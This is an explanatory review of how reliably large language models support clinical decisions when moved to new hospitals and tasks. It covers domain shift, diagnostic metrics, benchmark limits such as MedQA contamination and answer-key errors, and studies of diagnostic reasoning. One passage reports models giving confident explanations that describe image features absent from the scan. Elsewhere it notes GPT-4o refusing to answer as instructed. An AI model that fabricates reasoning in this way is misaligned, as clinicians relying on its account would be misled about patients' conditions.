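# Reliability of large language models for clinical decision support in new tasks and care settings

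## What changes when a clinical language model is moved

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Hospitals and clinics increasingly use LLMs for clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment. A team considering one of these systems usually starts from a published score that someone else measured with other patients, in another record system and often on another task. The team has to judge whether the model will do as well on its own wards.

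Many teams now face this decision. The American Medical Association reported that 38% of physicians used AI in practice in 2023 and 81% in 2026. Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026) cite this statistic in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* but warn that it includes documentation and scheduling tools, so the share for decision support alone must be lower. American hospitals also cannot assume that a regulator has checked the product, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision support functions from the legal definition of a medical device, as the US Food and Drug Administration (2026) explains in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

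### An agent places a medication order

An LLM learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that this training produces fluent answers but does not guarantee that they are true or logically sound. The training also provides no information about the individual patient. That information is in the electronic health record (EHR), the database and software a care provider uses to keep patient records.

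An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a record search or an order form, reads the result and picks the next step. The tools often use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format that programs use to read and write health records. Most commercial vendors of electronic health record systems support it.

One of the 300 test tasks in *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows the process on a small scale. A clinician asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and to order replacement if it is low. The agent also receives a text maintained by the hospital's record administrators. This text gives the code for the potassium test (2823-3 in LOINC, a standard catalogue of laboratory tests), the product code of the replacement drug and a dosing rule: 10 milliequivalents by mouth for every 0.1 below the threshold, to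 reach a level of 3.5. The agent searches the record for results under the test's code. If the newest result is 3.2, the shortfall is 0.3, so the agent calculates a dose of 30 milliequivalents and sends an order with the drug's code, the dose and the patient's number.

Most of what could go wrong after a move involves that second text. Jiang and colleagues keep it separate from the clinician's request because many hospitals configure their records in their own way. One hospital may have a given anticoagulant on its approved list, while another stocks a different brand or formulation. Test codes vary too. In the same set of tasks, magnesium is filed under the plain label "MG". If a second hospital filed potassium under a similar house label, an agent that still searched for 2823-3 would find no result and might treat the patient's potassium as unmeasured. The patient would then go without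 the drug, even though the same model had passed the test.

Longer tasks leave more room for such mismatches. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists, which take 27 tool calls on average. If every call had to succeed, and each did so 99% of the time independently of the others, an agent would complete about 76% of 27-call tasks. At 98% per call, it would complete about 58%. Real agents can sometimes notice an error and try again, so these estimates are too low, but a local quirk that lowers the success rate of each call by one percentage point can still lower the task completion rate by much more.

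### Domain shift and its kinds

The source setting is where a model was developed or tested, and the target setting is where a hospital plans to use it. Domain shift is any difference between the two settings that can change how well the model performs.

In statistical terms, domain shift in the narrow sense means that the joint distribution P(x, y) differs between source and target, where x is what the model reads about a patient and y is the right answer. P(x, y) describes how often each pairing of record and answer occurs. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, call this "data shift" and reserve "data drift" for gradual change over time. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a review of eye-care AI, uses "data drift" for both, so readers can't tell from the term alone which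 problem a paper is about. LLM vendors often don't disclose their training text, and a hospital must then compare itself with the setting where the model was tested.

Task shift falls outside the formula because the question has changed. Jiang and colleagues give an example without using the term. A chatbot can use guidelines alone to answer how hospitals treat community-acquired pneumonia. An agent that prepares a treatment plan for one patient with pneumonia must also calculate risk scores, check allergies and drug interactions, look up earlier cultures and local resistance patterns, and queue the orders for a physician to sign. A high score on the guideline question reflects ability in only a small part of that work.

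Case-mix shift means that the proportions of conditions or patient groups differ, so P(y) changes. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes pneumonia models for chest X-rays that were developed on pooled data from several hospitals with different pneumonia rates. The models still did not generalize to outside hospitals where the rate was different again. *AgentEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) imitates this shift for LLM agents by splitting one database into patients with common conditions and patients with rare ones.

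In a record-system shift, the patients may be the same while their records differ in tables, codes, templates or writing habits. In the notation above, P(x | y) changes because the same illness is recorded differently. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly deteriorated when the data software changed from CareVue to MetaVision. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and the model worked with both products after researchers modified its input. Changes to coding rules can have a similar effect. When American insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%.

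Population and language shift is a change in who the patients are or in the language staff use to write about them. Finlayson and colleagues cite a rheumatoid arthritis model, developed on data from a university hospital, that predicted outcomes much less well at a public safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Changes in language have been tested less. *ClinEnv* (2026) simulates a whole hospital stay with the model acting as the attending physician, but its cases come from one American academic centre, with English notes and American codes and prices. Its scores therefore provide very little evidence of how a model would perform at a hospital in Lyon or Osaka.

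Time shift can affect a model even when it stays in the same setting. As the spread of statins lowered heart risk in the population, an older model of cardiovascular risk gradually came to fit its patients less well. Definitions also change. *CodeClinic* (2026) notes that the criteria for sepsis screening and for starting drugs that raise blood pressure vary between institutions and evolve with the guidelines. Commercial LLMs may themselves change too. Yost and colleagues cite a study in which a widely used LLM's accuracy on a simple task fell from 84% to 51% within four months, a drop the study attributed to changes in the model's behaviour and opaque vendor updates. Few developers of clinical agents plan for these changes. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* and rated the detection and mitigation of drift as absent in about 98% of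 them.

These categories overlap in practice. A move from a teaching hospital to a community hospital can bring older patients, other note templates and a different threshold for admission all at once. It is hard to predict which difference will matter. Finlayson and colleagues list the arrival of high-sensitivity troponin tests, which detect heart damage at much lower levels, as a typical cause of problems. Yet when Subasri and colleagues looked at two Toronto hospitals that had switched to these tests, their monitoring detected no shift. At a third hospital, it detected a change in how often staff ran two other blood tests. Their model also transferred from academic to community hospitals but not in the other direction, so a change in hospital type predicts little by itself.

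Most of this evidence comes from older predictive models, which take a fixed list of values or an image as input. Renaming a column would break such a model, but an LLM that reads free text may well handle the change. An agent is less tolerant of such changes because it needs the right code to get any result back.

### The measures, and one example

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. A clinician who has received an alert needs this last number, which depends heavily on how common the disease is.

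Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A: 20% have the disease | Hospital B: 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Ill and missed | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Healthy and left alone | 720 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |
| F1 score | 0.78 | 0.26 |

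In hospital A, 180 of the 260 flagged patients are ill. In hospital B it is 18 of 116, so roughly five alerts in six are false. The general formula, with p for the share of patients who have the disease, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

An alert from this model multiplies the odds of disease by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1) in both hospitals. This raises the odds from 1:4 to more than 2:1 in one hospital, but from 1:49 to less than 1:5 in the other.

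Accuracy is 90% in both columns, so it does not show any of this. In hospital B, a rule that labelled every patient healthy would be 98% accurate but would miss every sick patient.

The example also makes the model look better than a real move would, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* explains why they often fall as well. Developers' test sets tend to contain more cases of obvious disease than a screening clinic sees, and obvious disease is easier to find.

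The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned items that are right (for alerts, the positive predictive value), and recall is the share of right items that the model returned (sensitivity). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and suits tasks whose answer is a list. If a patient's record holds five diagnoses and the model returns four, three of them right, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. An answer commonly counts as right only if it matches what the treating doctors recorded, so a reasonable alternative treatment can be marked wrong. *ClinEnv* acknowledges this limitation in its own scoring.

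Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Yost and colleagues describe a survival model for bladder cancer that sorted patients by risk effectively, but its predicted survival times were too inaccurate to quote to any individual. A change in case mix can also leave a model with good ranking but poor calibration. If the model in the table labelled each alert "69% likely", it would be perfectly calibrated in hospital A but would overstate the risk more than fourfold in hospital B.

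### Retraining and frozen models

A hospital that expects or finds a drop in performance can retrain the model, using local examples to change its weights (its internal parameters). Fine-tuning is a lighter form of retraining that starts from the finished model and adjusts some or all of its weights. The hospital can instead keep the model frozen, leaving its weights unchanged, and adapt only its inputs, tools or outputs.

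Retraining can work. Subasri and colleagues improved their Toronto model by training it across sites and by updating it when their monitoring detected a shift. But their model was small, they had data on 143,049 patients in seven hospitals, and the model predicted death within two weeks, an outcome every hospital already records. The right answer to a consultation question is much harder to obtain. Liu and colleagues needed a panel of 11 physicians and several rounds of review for their 100 tasks. A single clinic will rarely have many cases labelled this way, and privacy rules limit what it may send to an outside company for training.

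According to Sha and colleagues, each update after the first round requires new data, repeated testing and further clinical review, and an update that improves one task can weaken another. *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (2026) argues that training on one hospital's system also builds local addresses, drug lists and protocols into the model's weights, so the model fails where these differ. This argument favours the training-free method that the paper promotes, but the potassium example suggests that the concern is fair.

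Many of the strongest models are closed, meaning the vendor holds the weights and decides what customers may alter. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid this restriction but are less capable. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the best open model completed 19% of the tasks, compared with 46% for the best closed model. A hospital's training also applies only to the version it trained, which a newer release may outperform within months.

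For these reasons, much of the practical work leaves the model's weights unchanged. Staff can add local instructions, retrieved documents or lessons from earlier cases to the model's input, compare its answers with those of other models, or pass uncertain cases to a clinician. These methods assume that the weights stay fixed, but a hospital may not be able to tell whether they have if the model runs on a vendor's servers. Yost and colleagues report that vendors update commercial models without announcing it, and that only 21.5% of the radiology studies in one analysis gave both the model version and the date of access. A hospital that wants a fixed model has to get a specific version written into its contract or run an open model on its own machines.

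## What a score on medical benchmark questions shows

The published score a hospital starts from is often the share of exam questions a model answered correctly. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The best-known medical benchmark is MedQA, whose questions come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

### How MedQA works

Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests language models, includes a typical question. A 27-year-old woman has a genetic disease with a mutation in a chloride transporter. She has had chronic bronchitis, and her brother has similar infections and is infertile. The test-taker must choose what is most likely true of a vitamin deficiency that her illness could cause. The options are that the deficiency makes blood vessels grow into the cornea, causes confusion together with paralysed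 eye muscles and unsteady movement, gets worse with eating raw eggs, or slows blood clotting.

A model can answer the question by recognising cystic fibrosis, recalling that these patients absorb fat-soluble vitamins poorly, and knowing that a shortage of one of these, vitamin K, slows clotting. But the other three options all describe shortages of water-soluble vitamins, so a model could get the same mark by picking the odd one out, without working out what the patient has.

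The model gives a letter, and a program compares it with the answer key. Guessing among four options scores about 25%. The usual test set has 1,273 questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) puts the passing score on it at 60% and a human expert's score at 87%. The paper also uses MedMCQA, a set of short factual questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about abstracts of published studies.

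### Scores in 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the top MedQA score of 94.7%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored lowest at 67.5%. Scores on the other benchmarks have risen less. The best MedMCQA score was 83.8%, below the expert level of 90%, and the best PubMedQA score was 81.6%, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in 2023.

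MedQA scores can no longer separate the leading models. Vals AI stopped running the benchmark on new releases after 13 models had passed 95%. When it closed the leaderboard in April 2026, o1, a 2024 model, still ranked first with 96.5%. Even with 1,273 questions, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 94.7% runs from 93.3% to 95.8%, so a half-point lead is too small to show that one model is better than another.

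Errors in the answer keys make small differences in scores even harder to interpret. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions across four benchmarks on which 12 models all disagreed with the key. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. One PubMedQA question is whether a certain disability index is enough on its own to measure outcome after stroke. The key is "yes", but all 12 models answered "no". Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 65 of the 107 keys to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, although no clinician has confirmed this.

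The test set-up can matter more than the model. Two sources report similar scores for GPT-5: Vals AI measured 96.3%, and *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports 95.8%. But for Llama 4 Maverick, Vals AI measured 43.3%, while Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 89.9%. The two teams drew different samples from MedQA, but sampling can't explain a gap of 47 points. A likelier cause is the prompt or the program that reads the model's answer. Vals AI had this kind of trouble with Command R+, which sometimes left out the letter of its answer and scored 2.65% on the leaderboard, far below what guessing would score.

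A model that scores 95% on MedQA can recall a great deal of textbook medicine, read a dense clinical description in English and usually apply that knowledge to the description. By comparison, GPT-3.5 scored only 58.5% on the Vals AI leaderboard. A low score from a properly run test is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but a high score only shows that the model is worth testing further.

### Questions the model may have seen before

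MedQA has been public since 2020, so developers may have trained their models on its questions and answers, a problem called training-data contamination. If a model recalls an answer it could not have worked out, its score overstates how well it will handle new cases. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly without the training text.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for indirect signs by showing 12 models only the answer options and asking each to write the original question. A separate model judged whether the two questions matched. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest model reconstructed 9.3%. In multiple-choice form, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of those they could not.

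Accuracy fell by only 7.4 points on the second group, much less than it should have if the scores depended mainly on memory. Question difficulty may explain part of that drop, because an easy question is easier both to answer and to guess from its options. But the test can miss some contamination, because a model could remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

Newly written questions give better evidence. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), six leading models from late 2025 each wrote 50 difficult exam questions, voted on which questions were sound, and then took the full 300-question exam. A search of MedQA and the other public sets found no exact or near copies of the questions. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%. Most scored a few points lower than they had in Vals AI's MedQA tests, but that could be because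 the new questions were harder.

A weakness of this design is that models wrote the answer keys, and a question entered the exam only if at least four of the six models accepted it. That rule would remove many questions on which models disagree. Still, models that relied mainly on remembered MedQA answers could not have done this well. Contamination probably accounts for only a few points of MedQA scores.

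### Replacing the right answer

Every MedQA question has the right answer among its options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when it is missing. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step. The researchers argued that a model that had reasoned through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine had not changed.

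All six models scored lower. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26.5 and 36.8 percentage points, but the paper's text and table number these three models differently, so it is unclear how much each one lost.

The paper calls the falls in accuracy "relative", but they are percentage points. Llama's net loss was 26 of 68 questions, which is 38.2 points, or 47% of the 55 questions it had originally answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 lost 8.8 points, or about 10% of its original correct answers. The confidence intervals also need some caution, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74 and so seem to come from a set of 74 questions rather than the 68 in the study.

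These drops do not prove that the models were only matching patterns. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, dropped much less than the other four, so the weakness varies between LLMs. The altered questions also involve a different task. An exam question asks for the best option available. In the paper's example, the right answer was "Reassurance", and with that removed the examinee has to decide that every remaining option is wrong, not just worse than reassurance. This can be a matter of judgement, and 32 of the 100 altered questions failed the clinician's check.

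Nobody gave the altered questions to doctors, so we can't tell how much a good physician's score would have dropped. Also, a model that always chose "None of the other answers" would score 100% on the altered set, and the experiment lacks a control that would reveal this by including that option alongside the right answer.

All six models are now out of date. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) is the closest repeat with 2026 models. Afrasyab replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers is correct".

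| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy with the right answer removed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% | 2 |

The four models still picked a wrong option on 8% to 16% of the 300 questions. These falls in accuracy are far smaller than most of those in 2025, but the prompt made the test easier by telling the models that an option might say the answer was not listed. No clinician checked the altered questions and the control is missing here too, so some of the improvement may come from models following the hint. The improvement also depends on the benchmark, since the same models picked a wrong option on 25% to 41% of 200 MedMCQA questions.

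### Changing the number and wording of the options

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, varied the option list more systematically. They tested 15 open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on MedQA, MedMCQA and difficult cases published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) that ask what the doctor should do next. The open models answered 1,200 questions from each set, and the closed models answered 400. For each question, the researchers kept one to three wrong options (up to four in MedQA) and either left the right answer in place or replaced it with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

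Accuracy fell with each wrong option added to a question. On MedQA, Qwen 2.5 72B lost about 7 percentage points when a second wrong option was added and another 4 with a third. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model lost roughly twice as much at each step. A score therefore depends partly on how many options the test offers, and a doctor seeing a new patient has no list of options to choose from.

When researchers removed the right answer and left three wrong options plus "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in about half of the JAMA cases and a wrong treatment or test in the other half. GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" in only 30%. When the fourth option was instead "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it in 25% of cases, and when it was "I need assistance", in 20%. When the researchers offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the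 time.

Guo and colleagues conclude that larger models gain accuracy without a matching gain in their ability to hold back, which they call a "humility deficit". The evidence for this is mixed. In their main test, they had models answer immediately, with no written reasoning, while Afrasyab let models reason at length and saw far fewer errors. Guo and colleagues also don't report having clinicians check the altered questions. If a third of the questions would have failed such a check, as happened in the study by Bedi and colleagues, some of the choices marked wrong were defensible. Many of the 17 models are also much smaller than any a hospital would buy, so the average results across all of them look worse than a current product's would.

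The finding about wording is harder to dismiss, because the cases and the wrong options stayed the same and only the wording of the opt-out option changed. Offering a model an "I don't know" option is weak support for any vendor claim that the model will indicate uncertainty.

### Taking the options away

The simplest change is to remove the options and have the model write its own answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of practice questions for the American exam. Mean accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two models that Google had specialised for medicine lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points.

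Some of this fall is unrelated to medical ability. Without its options, the cystic fibrosis question above can be answered with anything true about a vitamin deficiency. "Night blindness", a sign of vitamin A deficiency, would be a good answer, but it would be marked wrong because the grader accepted only answers that meant the same as the key. So 50.9% probably underestimates what these models know, although 82.3% overestimates what they can produce without being shown options.

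Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger one led by 10.1 points when the questions included answer options and by 13.4 points when they did not, and the gap widened in all six pairs. Hospitals that keep patient data on their own machines often have to use a smaller model, and a multiple-choice score will understate how far that model trails the best ones.

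Free-text answers also need a grader, which is usually another LLM. Afrasyab shows how much the choice of grader can matter. He took 50 health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message and checked whether four models noticed that information was missing. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, while the three models from other companies rated 30% of them as overconfident on average. Two independent clinicians also graded a sample of 50 replies from all four models. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while the model graders approved between 66% and 84% of the same replies. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a company's own model is a poor choice as the only grader.

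### Removing and swapping images

Some benchmarks include an X-ray, a skin photograph or a tissue slide with the question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined six models on six such benchmarks. Most of their stress tests used questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and JAMA. GPT-5's results are typical of the stronger models.

| Change to the question | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
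|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, NEJM questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options shuffled, image present | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options shuffled, image absent | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, image present | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, image absent | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
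| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

GPT-5 lost under 4 points on the JAMA benchmark without the images because the text alone usually gives enough information to answer, and clinicians who rated the benchmark agreed. A high JAMA score is therefore poor evidence that a model can read images.

Clinicians judged 175 of the questions impossible to answer without the image. Random guessing would score 20% on these, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. Gu and colleagues attribute this to memorised questions and to associations between wording and diagnoses. A physician who had to guess would probably also beat 20% by choosing common conditions, but nobody measured this. The prompt told the models to reply only with an option. GPT-4o often refused anyway, which is safer but left it with a score of 3.4%.

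Shuffling the answer options did little harm to accuracy when the image was present. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 improved by 2 to 5 points, GPT-4o barely changed and o4-mini lost about 3. The paper's warning that models change their answers after trivial edits therefore applies mainly to questions with missing information. In Afrasyab's test of newer models on 100 text-only MedQA questions, shuffling changed three models' accuracy by at most 1 point and raised GPT-5.5's by 4.

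The most worrying result came from swapping the images in questions so that the correct answer changed. Accuracy fell by 24 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models tested, while GPT-4o gained 5 points from a very low base. The test had only 40 questions, and some of the new images may have been harder to read than the originals. But a model that keeps to the usual diagnosis when the scan shows something else could seriously harm patients.

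Gu and colleagues also read the explanations models gave for their answers. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image, and in other cases a long explanation built on an early misreading and made it worse. The audit gives examples of convincing explanations that were false, but doesn't report how often they occurred. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy in every model except o4-mini.

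### A checklist for reading a score

- Question format: did the model choose from a list or write its own answer? If it wrote its own, who graded it, and did clinicians check the grader?
- Completeness of the case: did the question supply every finding the model needed? MedQA does. Stepwise diagnostic cases make the model ask for findings, and real records mix them with irrelevant text.
- Presence in training data: when did the questions become public, and did the model's training end before that? Scores on questions written after training ended deserve more weight.
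- Comparator: which people answered the same questions? In the study by Prem and colleagues, physicians from internal medicine, neurology and general surgery scored 85.6% on 90 questions drawn from across the specialties. The 94.4% beside it for LLMs counts a question as correct if at least three of six models got it right, so it isn't the score of any product on sale.
- Model version: does the score belong to the exact version and settings on offer? Vals AI measured 92.1% for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning switched on and 75.4% with it switched off.

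## Performance on new clinical tasks

Ward care, unlike a MedQA question, requires someone to gather the findings by asking about symptoms, examining the patient and ordering tests, and then to act on the diagnosis. Moving a model from exam questions to a ward is therefore a task shift.

In an early test published in *Nature Medicine*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated language models on 2,400 real hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases. The models had to request the test results they wanted before naming a diagnosis. They diagnosed patients less accurately than clinicians did, as Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) recount in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

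Those models are long out of date, but evaluations that use old records are still limited because a record holds results only for the tests that the treating doctors ordered. When a model in the simulation by Bani-Harouni and colleagues requests any other test, the program replies that it is unavailable and prompts the model to choose again. This steers the model towards the doctors' choices, and nobody can tell whether the requested test would have helped.

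Newer models also do better on knowledge questions than on patient cases. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question on a prenatal diagnosis exam correctly. On questions that described a patient, the best model scored up to 25 percentage points lower than the chief physician who took the same exam.

### Cases revealed in stages

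*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. They received each case in stages and had to give a differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms), then choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan the treatment. Each model completed every case three times, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

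*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the researchers' hospital group, Mass General Brigham, reports that the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but that all 21 failed on the differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The paper makes the slightly weaker claim that failure rates for the differential "often" exceeded 80%.

Much of this contrast seems to come from the marking rule. The questions ask for every option that applies, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included all the right options and none of the wrong ones. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all eight right in only 17% of attempts and fail the other 83%. A model is much less likely to fail a question with one obvious answer.

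The rule also treats all mistakes alike. A model would fail if it left out a blood clot in the lung or if it listed the clot and added one unlikely infection. The omission could kill the patient, while the extra item might lead only to an unnecessary blood test.

Rao and colleagues also report average accuracy, which must give some credit for partly right answers because it ranges from 81% to 90% across the models. In their regression, accuracy was 13 points above the reference category for final diagnosis questions and 8 points below it for differential questions. The models were therefore weaker at the start of a case, but the gap was about 21 points, much smaller than the gap of more than 70 points implied by the failure rates.

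The paper's summary measure, PrIME-LLM, also needs careful interpretation. Each model's accuracy on five types of question sets the corners of a pentagon, and the score is the pentagon's area as a share of the largest possible area. Because area grows with the square of length, a model that is 90% accurate on every type scores 0.81. Squaring alone would turn an accuracy range of 81% to 90% into scores of 0.66 to 0.81, a spread about as wide as the reported 0.64 to 0.78. The paper presents the wider spread in PrIME-LLM scores as evidence of differences that plain accuracy hides, but the two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

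The researchers probably lowered the scores by leaving the reasoning setting off in models that had one and by providing no search tools or guidelines. A hospital would normally use both. The final diagnosis was easier because a model that got the differential wrong still received the correct information for the next stage, so its early errors did not carry forward. In TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, senior author Marc Succi describes the model as ordering its own laboratory tests and working from the results. In the paper, the information arrives in a fixed order regardless of what the model requests. The 90% figure is therefore little evidence of how well a model would perform if it directed the workup itself.

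### Real emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can handle a new task. The researchers gave o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, unedited text from the health records of 76 patients in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model listed up to five possible diagnoses at each of three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after an emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two experienced physicians wrote their own lists from the same text.

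Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it. The table gives the share of correct lists, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of cases.

| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (56–77) | 55.3% (44–66) | 50.0% (39–61) |
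| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% (61–81) | 61.8% (51–72) | 52.6% (42–63) |
| Admission | 81.6% (71–89) | 78.9% (69–87) | 69.7% (59–79) |

The intervals are wide and overlap, but the model and the physicians judged the same patients, so comparing their results directly is more precise than comparing the separate intervals. The study's analysis found significant differences at the first two points and no significant difference on admission. At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients, and the better physician was right for 42.

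*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the text at triage included the nurse's note, the vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. By the second point, it also included the emergency doctor's reasoning, and on admission the ward doctor's assessment and plan. So the later scores partly measure how well a reader can pick up the diagnosis that the treating doctors had already reached. The triage score is more informative about the model's own ability, although the model still had the presumptive diagnosis.

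The grading was careful but not fully independent. The two graders were study authors who had also decided each patient's true diagnosis after reading the whole record, including later visits. They gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing the rest. The blinding worked, as one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

The comparison was also narrower than some headlines suggested, including KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*. The two physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they had to work from text alone, whereas an emergency doctor can see how ill a patient looks and ask another question. The sample also left out everyone who went home from the emergency department, so the study could not measure how often the model would raise a false alarm about a patient with a minor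 complaint.

All 76 patients came from one academic hospital over two weeks. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study doesn't analyze where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. So few patients would have provided very little data for such an analysis. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, says in the KIOS story that the model would be unlikely to do so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

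OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, nearly two years ago. A hospital choosing a model now could expect a newer one to do at least as well on the same task, though nobody has repeated this experiment with models available in late 2026.

The study also tested o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, on other tasks. On 136 published diagnostic puzzles, it chose the correct next test in 87.5% of cases and an unhelpful one in 1.5%. On five cases about treatment and other next steps, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. Five cases is a very small sample, but the estimated difference was 48 points, with a confidence interval from 38 to 59. These results suggest that LLMs can do more than recognise the diagnosis in a completed case.

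### Why the two studies differ

Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs are weak at forming a differential diagnosis, but Brodeur and colleagues found that one LLM did this better than two physicians. Both studies tested o1, so a better model alone can't explain why their findings differ.

Scoring explains a large part of the difference. The Boston study counted a list of five diagnoses as correct if one of them was right or very close, with no penalty for the other four. Rao and colleagues failed an answer if it had even one wrong option. Brodeur and colleagues also used 18 teaching cases at the triage stage to measure what share of the conditions a doctor must not miss appeared in each list, ignoring extra diagnoses. The median share for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for physicians or GPT-4.

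The stage of the workup also matters, but its effect is hard to isolate in the MSD Manual cases because the type of question changes with the stage. The Boston study used the same question at all three stages. With less information at triage than at admission, o1 scored 14.5 points lower, a smaller drop than the physicians' 23.6 and 19.7 points.

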